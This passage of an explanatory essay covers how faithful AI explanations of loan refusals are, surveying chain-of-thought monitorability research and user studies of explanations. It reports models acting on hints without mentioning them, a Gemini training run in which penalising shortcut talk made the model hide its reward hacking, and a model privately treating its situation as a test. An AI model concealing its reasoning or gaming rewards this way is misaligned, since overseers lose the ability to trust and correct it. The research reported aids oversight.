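Zaman and Srivastava think the hint test confuses unfaithful reasoning with incomplete reasoning. A model's calculations involve a huge number of values, so any account in words must omit most of them. They repeated the test with three small language models. The hints were a professor's opinion, a line of metadata containing the answer, and black squares that marked an option. The test classed at least 80% of the chains of thought as unfaithful in every combination of model, hint and question set.

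They then replaced each of these chains with three dots. If the answer changed, the chain had contributed to the original answer even though it never mentioned the hint. The answer changed more than 20% of the time in many combinations, and 60% of the time in one.

In the loan example, the manager's note might lead the model to write at length about the missed payment and ignore the income, and that one-sided text might then lead it to refuse the loan. The text would be part of how the model reached its decision, but an applicant who read it would learn nothing about the manager's note.

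Zaman and Srivastava also generated 128 answers to each question to see whether the hint would eventually come up. If *n* of the answers switched to the hinted option and *c* of those mentioned the hint, the chance that at least one of *k* randomly chosen answers mentions it is

1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k)

where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose *b* things from *a*. With the professor's opinion, this chance reached almost 90% for one model at *k* = 16, though it stayed below 50% for the other two. With metadata and black squares, extra attempts hardly helped. Zaman and Srivastava conclude that much of the silence about the professor was incompleteness.

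The 90% figure is less impressive than it looks, because a model that mentions the hint in only 13% of its answers will mention it at least once in 16 attempts about 89% of the time. An applicant gets only one letter, so the rate for a single answer is the relevant one.

Their objection is right that a chain of thought may have shaped the answer even if it omits a hint. But that chain of thought would still be inadequate as an explanation of a refusal, because the test counts only hints that reversed the decision. A refusal letter that omitted such a factor would leave out what the applicant most needed to know.

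### When a model has no need to write its reasons down

Language models seem more likely to reveal a reason in their text when it is harder to use. In *Where does hint following and concealment arise?*, Dhoot reports that the eleven models tested readily followed simple hints, even wrong ones. When using a hint required some calculation, the models had to write out the calculation, which made the hint visible.

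This is a problem for loan applicants because the factors a lender should not use tend to be simple. A model needs no calculation to take account of a foreign surname, a postcode or a manager's opinion. It could act on any of these without mentioning them, while its chain of thought showed careful arithmetic about income.

AI developers use chains of thought to watch for misbehaviour. They call a model *monitorable* if an observer can tell what it is doing, including whether it will cause harm. This standard is less demanding than the applicant's, because a developer may be able to stop a harmful action after reading a partial account, but an applicant needs to know which factor led to the refusal. *Monitoring Monitorability* found that leading models were generally but not perfectly monitorable, and that longer chains of thought were typically easier to monitor.

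The outlook had worsened by late 2026. *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (Wang, Low and colleagues at OpenAI, 2026) examined two abilities that could make written reasoning less useful. The first is solving problems without writing any reasoning, and the second is *controllability*, the ability to change what the chain of thought contains on request.

The first ability improved as models got better at predicting text, which researchers measure by *perplexity*:

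perplexity = exp(−(1/N) × Σ ln pᵢ)

Here *N* is the number of words in a test text and *pᵢ* is the probability the model gave to the word that came next. A perplexity of 10 means that the model was as uncertain, on average, as if it were choosing among ten equally likely words. Lower perplexity is better, and developers work hard to reduce it. The blog post *Hillclimbing perplexity is bad for chain-of-thought monitorability* (draganover, 2026) collects more evidence for the same pattern. Ordinary progress therefore tends to make the written steps less necessary. Some changes to the models' architecture had the same effect.

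Wang and colleagues found that controllability can increase with reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards, and with training on text written by other models. Earlier in 2026, however, OpenAI had found that controllability was surprisingly low and fell with longer reasoning and with further training after the initial stage. But Cheng (2026) points out in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* that Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro had higher controllability than any model current in October, and that nobody noticed at its release because the benchmark did not exist yet.

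Wang and colleagues call both abilities imperfect proxies for monitorability. A model that could skip the written steps may still write them, and one that could alter its reasoning on request may never do so unasked. Wang and colleagues still expect more capable models to be harder to monitor through their chains of thought. *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026) reports that the British government's AI Security Institute also found many of the properties that monitorability depends on weakening, some faster than it had expected.

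Capable language models have long been able to work out the toy loan model's score without writing anything, because it is a sum of three small numbers.

### How training on explanations can make them less truthful

Developers can try to stop models leaving out reasons by rewarding good explanations and penalising bad ones, but Google found by accident that this can go wrong. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) describes a training run in which a penalty for taking shortcuts also applied to the model's written reasoning. A shortcut here means getting a high score without doing the task properly, for example by exploiting a flaw in how a program checks the answers.

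Cheng quotes figures from Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026). During training, terms related to shortcuts became 61% less frequent in the model's reasoning, while features associated with shortcuts became 26% more common in its solutions. The share of shortcuts that the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% at the start of training to 36.4% by the end.

If the number of shortcuts also rose by 26%, there were 126 at the end for every 100 at the start. Unmentioned shortcuts would have risen from about 11 to 46, while mentioned ones fell from 89 to 80. Someone who looked only at the vocabulary would have concluded that the penalty was working.

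A small calculation shows why training can have this effect. Suppose a model gets 1 point for passing a test, and a grader deducts 0.5 points if the reasoning mentions a shortcut. The shortcut always passes, and honest work passes 60% of the time. The model then averages 1 point if it uses the shortcut without mentioning it, 0.6 points if it does honest work, and 0.5 points if it uses the shortcut and mentions it.

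| What the model does | Average reward |
|---|---|
| Takes the shortcut and mentions it | 0.5 |
| Does the work honestly | 0.6 |
| Takes the shortcut and does not mention it | 1.0 |

The penalty makes honest work score higher than openly taking a shortcut, as the developer intended. But taking the shortcut without mentioning it scores higher still, and training reinforces whatever scores highest. This can happen without any intention to deceive, because the model's writing varies and the grader rewards the versions that don't mention the shortcut.

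Google's evidence comes from one small run that was not part of any production model. Google compared it with a similar run in which the grader could not see the reasoning. Mentions of shortcuts stayed roughly constant in that second run, which suggests that the penalty caused the model to stop mentioning them in the first.

Letting a grader see a model's reasoning during training does not always cause noticeable harm. OpenAI discovered that graders had been able to read the chains of thought of some recent models during training, and Anthropic has made the same mistake. OpenAI presented evidence that its models had not become harder to monitor as a result. *A review of "Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL"*, by the outside AI safety group Redwood Research, mostly agrees with OpenAI's analysis. Letting a grader see the reasoning may put less pressure on the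 model to change it than penalizing the model for what it reveals there.

The choice of reward matters too. Bakker and Anwar (2026), in *Monitorability Is Trainable*, describe training that rewards a chain of thought for being informative about the model's own output. They measure this by mutual information:

I(C; Y) = H(Y) − H(Y | C)

*C* is the chain of thought, *Y* is the output, and *H* measures uncertainty. If a lender refuses half of its applicants, the uncertainty about a decision is one bit. If the reasoning always reveals the decision, it removes all of that uncertainty and so carries one bit of information. Bakker and Anwar tried this on three models whose reasoning had become less monitorable in different ways, and it improved all three.

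This is encouraging for developers who want to predict what a model will do, but it is weaker protection against false reasons. A model that wrote "the income is too low" before every refusal and "the income is sufficient" before every approval would score the full bit, even if it had based its decisions on postcode.

A lender could repeat Google's accident without training a model from scratch. Suppose it adjusts its letter-writing model to favour letters that lead to few complaints. Letters that mention a missed payment prompt some people to check their files and complain, so the model's letters would gradually stop mentioning missed payments, without anyone at the lender intending it.

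### Translating internal activity into text

An auditor with access to the model can try to avoid relying on what it writes by examining its *activations*, the long lists of numbers it computes while processing a text. People can't read these numbers directly, so researchers have trained language models to translate them.

The difficulty is that nobody has a dictionary. *LatentQA* trains a model to answer questions about another model's activations, using examples for which the researchers generated approximate answers. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, do without such answers. Their method works as follows:

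1. Take an activation *h* from the model under study.
2. A copy of the model, the *verbaliser* V, turns *h* into a short text.
3. Another copy, the *reconstructor* R, sees only the text and tries to rebuild the numbers.
4. Train both copies to make the difference between *h* and R(V(*h*)) as small as possible.

Anthropic's *Natural language autoencoders* explains why the method turns the text back into an activation. Nobody knows exactly what an activation encodes, so researchers can't check a translation directly, but they can compare the rebuilt activation with the original. For the toy applicant, the verbaliser might write "applicant with one missed payment, probably heading for a refusal". If the reconstructor can closely rebuild the activation from that description, the description must have preserved much of the information.

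A good reconstruction does not guarantee that every word in the translation is true. If the activations for "one missed payment" and "heavily in debt" are similar, a translation that wrongly mentions debt may rebuild the numbers almost as well as an accurate one. The two copies also learn together, so they could in principle come to use a word in a sense no human reader would guess. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues note that their training does not explicitly reward translations for being faithful, or even interpretable.

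They therefore checked the translations in other ways. They varied the prompt to see whether the translation changed accordingly. With a loan model, for example, an auditor could remove the missed payment from the file and check that it also disappeared from the translation. They also compared the results with those of other methods of studying activations, and gave the tool to AI agents investigating a model with a deliberately planted fault. Agents with the tool did better than those without it. In a pre-release audit of Claude Opus 4.6, the translations indicated that the model sometimes represented its situation as a test without writing this in its output, and independent methods supported this finding.

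Anthropic now bases some of its production monitors on such tools. Lindsey (2026) explains in *Interpretability team priorities update* that the tools have become more urgent because a recent model, Claude Mythos 5.2, is much better than its predecessors at solving problems without writing out its reasoning. But even Lindsey's team, which builds the tools and has full access to the models, judges them not yet reliable enough to be a primary line of defence.

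Even a correct translation shows only what information the model represented, not whether the model used it to refuse an applicant. To find out whether the applicant's postcode mattered, the auditor would have to change it and see whether the decision changed. The auditor could run this test without a translation, although a translation might suggest trying the postcode.

### Letters about another system's decision

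If a lender keeps the toy formula and has a language model write the letters, the language model has no reasons of its own to report, because it did not make the decision. Even a perfectly faithful chain of thought would describe how the model wrote the letter, but the applicant wants to know how the formula produced a 6.

If the lender gives the language model only the application and the word "refused", the model can only guess the reason, without having seen the lender's other decisions. It may well guess low income, because that is a common reason to refuse a loan. A lender that sent out such guesses could easily break the American rule that the stated reasons must accurately describe the factors the lender actually considered.

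The lender can avoid the guesswork by treating the language model as a translator of its records:

1. The scoring software logs the inputs, the points for each, the total and the threshold.
2. A fixed rule, which the lender wrote in advance, selects the reasons and counterfactuals that the letter must contain.
3. The language model receives these and puts them into plain language.
4. A separate program compares every factor and number in the draft with the log, and rejects the draft if anything is missing, added or changed.
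5. If the draft fails, the lender sends a standard letter with the figures filled in.

A draft that says the lender requires an income of 40,000 euros would fail, because the log contains no such threshold. A draft that mentions "aspects of your credit history" would also fail if the rule required naming the missed payment. Checking a letter against a log is much easier than finding out why a language model wrote something, and it works even if the model is completely opaque.

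The lender should test the arrangement with records in which the true reason for refusal is surprising. For example, it could use an applicant with a high income and a perfect payment record whom the formula refused because they had lived at their address for only a very short time. A language model that relies on what refusal letters usually contain may cite income instead. The lender could also apply the hint test to the letter writer by adding an irrelevant surname or postcode to the material and checking whether the letter changes.

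The language model should also run the formula to answer follow-up questions, because a fluent guess could just as easily be wrong. If the applicant asks whether an income of 40,000 euros would have been enough, the formula gives 8 − 3 + 2 = 7, so the model should answer no.

With only three inputs, the standard letter would give the applicant nearly all the information they need, and it could not contain an invented reason. A language model is more useful for translating the letter into the applicant's language or answering questions about it. If the scoring model is complex, the log will contain an attribution or a counterfactual instead of a readable sum. If that explanation misrepresents how the scoring model reached its decision, the language model's letter can match the log exactly and still be wrong about the decision.

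## Whether explanations help the people who receive them

A refusal letter can describe the lender's model correctly and still be no use to the applicant. To find out whether explanations help, researchers have to try them on people, and they measure three different outcomes:

- **Understanding:** people can predict what the system will do. Someone who understands the toy formula can work out what score a different income would have given.
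- **Better decisions:** people notice when the system is wrong and act on it. A loan officer overrules a bad recommendation, or an applicant contests a refusal that rests on a stranger's missed payment.
- **Trust or acceptance:** people believe in the system and go along with its decisions.

An explanation that increases trust helps the recipient only if the system is trustworthy. Trust is also easy to measure badly. *Is Trust Correlated With Explainability in AI?*, a 2025 meta-analysis, covers 90 studies, of which 60 measured trust mainly with questionnaires and 30 used other methods, such as interviews and observation.

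### Clear models and overlooked mistakes

*Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues, 2018) tested all three outcomes in four online experiments with 3,800 people. Participants estimated the prices of New York apartments with the help of a model, which was a weighted sum like the toy formula. Everyone in an experiment saw the same apartments and the same predictions, but only some saw the model's weights, such as $350,000 per bathroom. The model used either two features or eight.

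In the first experiment, 1,250 people took part, including a group who had no model. The others guessed what the model would predict for each apartment, saw its actual prediction, and then gave their own estimate of the price. The researchers calculated

simulation error = |m − g| and deviation = |m − e|

where *m* is the model's prediction, *g* is the participant's guess at it and *e* is the participant's own estimate.

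People who saw the weights of the two-feature model guessed its predictions much better than the other groups, by roughly 0.9 standard deviations. They also reported slightly more confidence in their model than people with the opaque eight-feature model, but they did not follow it more closely. On ordinary apartments, they would have been more accurate if they had copied the model.

The last apartment had one bedroom and three bathrooms. The model added $700,000 for the second and third bathrooms without adjusting for this unusual combination. People who could see the model's weights corrected the resulting overestimate less than people who could not. The difference was only about 0.2 standard deviations, but it was the opposite of what we would expect if transparency exposed mistakes. It appeared again in the second experiment, which used typical American prices, and in the fourth, where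 it was nearly 0.4 standard deviations.

The effect of seeing the model's weights did not appear in the third experiment, in which people estimated every price before they heard about the model. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues suspected that the weights had distracted people from the apartment, so in the fourth experiment they warned some participants that the combination of bedrooms and bathrooms was unusual. With the warning, seeing the weights no longer made a significant difference.

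Something similar could happen at the toy lender. Suppose a typing error turns a 20-year-old applicant's two years at the address into 22. The score is now 7 − 3 + 22 = 26. A loan officer who has the formula may check the addition, find it correct and approve the loan. An officer who sees only the application and the score might wonder how anyone could get 26, and then notice the applicant's age. An automatic warning about the impossible entry would help both officers.

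This is not a good argument for hiding formulas. The participants were laypeople who were paid the same however well they did, and they had little time to study the model. The researchers chose the three-bathroom apartment because they could read the weights and see where the model would fail. Transparency helped them find the mistake in advance, and might help an auditor do the same, although it did not help the participants.

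### More trust without better decisions

Explanations can also make people rely on a system too much. In *Is Conversational XAI All You Need?* (2025), explanations improved people's understanding and increased their trust, which partly accounted for their greater over-reliance on the AI. People with more trust were more likely to accept advice that corrected their mistakes, but they were also more likely to give up a correct answer when the AI was wrong, which cancelled out the benefit.

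A study that measures only agreement cannot separate these effects. *Fairness Explanations Improve Fairness In Human-AI Decision Making* (2026) describes an experiment in which 48 people made parole decisions with an AI. They agreed with it 58.9% of the time without fairness explanations and 56.6% with them. With so few people, the true effect could be anything from a fall of about seven points to a rise of two. The figures also count agreement whether or not the AI was right, so even a large fall could have meant better or worse judgment.

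Well-written explanations don't necessarily lead to better decisions. In *Quality Without Usefulness*, Lukassen, Herrmann and colleagues (2026) had language models turn the SHAP values behind energy forecasts into fluent explanations. Readers judged how inaccurate each forecast was. They were right 39.2% of the time with the explanation and 41.7% without it, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Across the experiments, explanations made readers more confident, and mismatched explanations did so about as much as matching ones.

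But the readers were language models, GPT-4o and DeepSeek-R1, so this is weak evidence about people. Lukassen and colleagues also cite a 2021 study by Jesus and colleagues, in which LIME and SHAP led to less accurate decisions than the raw data alone.

### Explanations with nothing in them

Suppose the toy lender writes, "We considered your income, payment record and address, and your application did not meet our criteria." This looks like an explanation but tells the applicant nothing new. Researchers call such explanations *placebic*, after the placebos in drug trials.

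*Beyond Satisfaction* (Shymanski, Brue and Sen, 2025) summarises several experiments with empty explanations. In 2019, Eiband and colleagues tested a system that recommended healthy choices and found that empty explanations increased people's trust in it as much as real ones did. Pias and colleagues found that people were much more likely to agree with an AI classifier if they got an empty explanation than if they got none. Liu's results are less worrying, because empty explanations increased trust when people thought they came from a human but not when they thought they came from a machine.

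Shymanski and colleagues then ran their own experiment with 189 Americans in three equal groups. Participants chose the best age for imaginary people to start claiming a state pension. After each of ten practice cases, everyone saw the right answer. One group also got a useful explanation, for example that someone with a long lifespan should claim later to get higher monthly payments. Another group got an empty one, for example that claiming at 70 would pay this person the most. Everyone then did ten more cases without help.

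| Explanation during practice | Average error in the test |
|---|---|
| None | 2.87 years |
| Empty | 3.05 years |
| Useful | 2.52 years |

People who received useful explanations made significantly smaller errors than people who received empty ones, but both groups were equally satisfied with the AI that had explained the answers. A lender that surveyed its customers about their satisfaction could therefore conclude that letters with empty explanations were working well.

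However, all three groups in the experiment were about equally satisfied with the practice, including the one that got no explanations, so the results do not show that empty explanations please people. Satisfaction depended more on how well people did, since those who made smaller errors tended to feel better prepared.

Some studies have found that people are harder to fool. *How model accuracy and explanation fidelity influence user trust* (2019) paired classifiers of different accuracy with faithful explanations, random explanations or no explanation. Explanations never increased the trust people reported, and they reduced it for the most accurate classifier. People distrusted the least accurate classifier whatever explanation came with it. But they were labelling the same material themselves, so they could see the classifier's mistakes. A refused applicant sees one decision and usually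 has no way to tell whether it was right.

*Explanation format does not matter; but explanations do* (2025) found that every format of explanation increased trust. Explanations written as rules raised the average score on a trust questionnaire from 56.4 to 59.9, less than half a standard deviation. Since the format mattered so little, some of the increase may have come from simply receiving an explanation.

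### AI-assisted court rulings

Researchers at University College Dublin and Trinity College Dublin asked 859 UK adults to imagine that a court had ruled against them with the help of AI. One group learned how the AI worked, another learned how it reached its recommendation, and a third got no explanation. The results appear in ResponseSource's November 2026 press release, *People trust unfavourable AI-assisted court decisions*.

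On a seven-point scale, confidence that the process was reliable rose from 2.82 without an explanation to 4.22 with one. Emotional trust rose from 2.72 to 3.60. The intention to appeal fell from 5.26 to 4.46 among people who learned how the AI worked, and to 4.33 among those who learned how it had reached its recommendation. Both figures are above the scale's midpoint, so the explanations weakened people's intention to appeal but did not remove it.

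The researchers think explanations build trust by making the process seem fair. Feeling respected was the largest factor, accounting for 61% to 72% of the link between explanations and trust. This evidence is weaker than the rest because the researchers controlled who got an explanation but not who felt respected. People who already trusted the court may have been more likely to feel respected by it.

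### Reassured or placated

One can read these results as good news. People who lose a case may suspect that a machine decided it arbitrarily, and an explanation can correct that impression. If the ruling was sound, not appealing saves them time and money. Marius Claudy, one of the researchers, says explanations show that the court respects people's need to understand a decision that affects them. That respect has some value even if it doesn't change the outcome.

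The same results would appear if the explanations had merely placated people, as Metikoš fears legal explanations will. If people respond mainly to being treated with respect, a courteous explanation with no useful content might discourage appeals almost as well as an informative one, even when the court is wrong. *Adjust for Trust* (2025) cites earlier findings that people tend to believe long, plausible explanations without checking them closely.

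People's sense of fairness cannot show whether explanations help them, because it depends heavily on whether the decision favoured them. The psychologist Christina Pfeuffer and co-authors ran an experiment with 929 people on AI systems that allocate resources. They varied how transparent the system was and whether its decision favoured the participant. A favourable outcome was the strongest single predictor of whether people found the system fair, trusted it and accepted it.

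The Dublin results fit both readings because, as far as the press release shows, the researchers did not vary whether the ruling was correct. A fall in appeals is good if people drop hopeless ones and bad if they drop justified ones. Some invented figures for loan refusals show why the total is not enough:

| What the applicant gets | Contest a wrong refusal | Contest a correct refusal | Contest overall, if 10% of refusals are wrong |
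|---|---|---|---|
| No explanation | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| A letter that placates | 30% | 30% | 30% |
| A letter that informs | 70% | 20% | 25% |

Both letters reduce the total, and the informative one reduces it more. A researcher who counted only complaints would see two successful letters, although one of them stops 40% of the justified complaints. The useful measure is

discrimination = share who contest wrong decisions − share who contest correct ones

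This is zero for the letter that placates and 50 percentage points for the one that informs.

### What a user test should measure

To apply this to the toy lender, researchers could give every participant the same refusal, with a score of 6. Half would learn from their background story that they really had missed a payment, and half that they had never missed one. Each participant would then get one of four responses:

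1. A refusal with no reasons.
2. An empty explanation.
3. A letter that names the missed payment.
4. A letter that says only that four years at the address would have been enough.

The last letter is true, so it would test whether an operator can placate people just by choosing which facts to mention. If people with a wrong file contested less often after reading it than after getting no reasons, the letter would have harmed them. The study would not need to be much larger than existing ones. With 107 people in each of the eight groups, about as many in total as in Dublin, it would have an 80% chance of detecting a 27-point difference in discrimination between two letters.

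An error in the file is the easiest kind to build into a test, because the lender would accept that it was an error. Decisions can also be wrong for other reasons, such as a formula that gives too much weight to the address, and a letter that exposes an incorrect payment in the file may not reveal this. A test should therefore include several kinds of error and report the results for each.

People who imagine a refusal may also behave differently from people who need the money. Nuffield Foundation's *AI and justice* (2026), a review of AI in British justice, found no study of how AI affected the people whose cases it had helped to handle. A lender or court could randomly assign different explanations to real decisions and count the resulting complaints. Independent reviewers would then have to decide a random sample of the cases again, including uncontested ones, to find wrong decisions that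 people had accepted.

Researchers should test understanding separately, by asking people to predict the system's decisions in new cases. For example, they could ask whether an income of 40,000 euros would have been enough for the toy applicant to get the loan. Asking only whether a higher income would help is too easy, because most people would guess the answer without a letter. For loan officers, who decide with the system's help, researchers should count how often they accept its correct recommendations and how often they overrule its mistakes. An officer who always agreed with the system would accept every correct recommendation but overrule none of the mistakes.

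Researchers can still ask about trust, but they should compare the answers with those of people who got an empty explanation, and report the results separately for right and wrong decisions. In *Trust Me on This* (2026), people saw pairs of AI answers and did not always trust the objectively better one more. If a lender's letter explaining a refusal makes applicants trust wrong refusals as much as correct ones, the lender should rewrite it, even if applicants say they like it.
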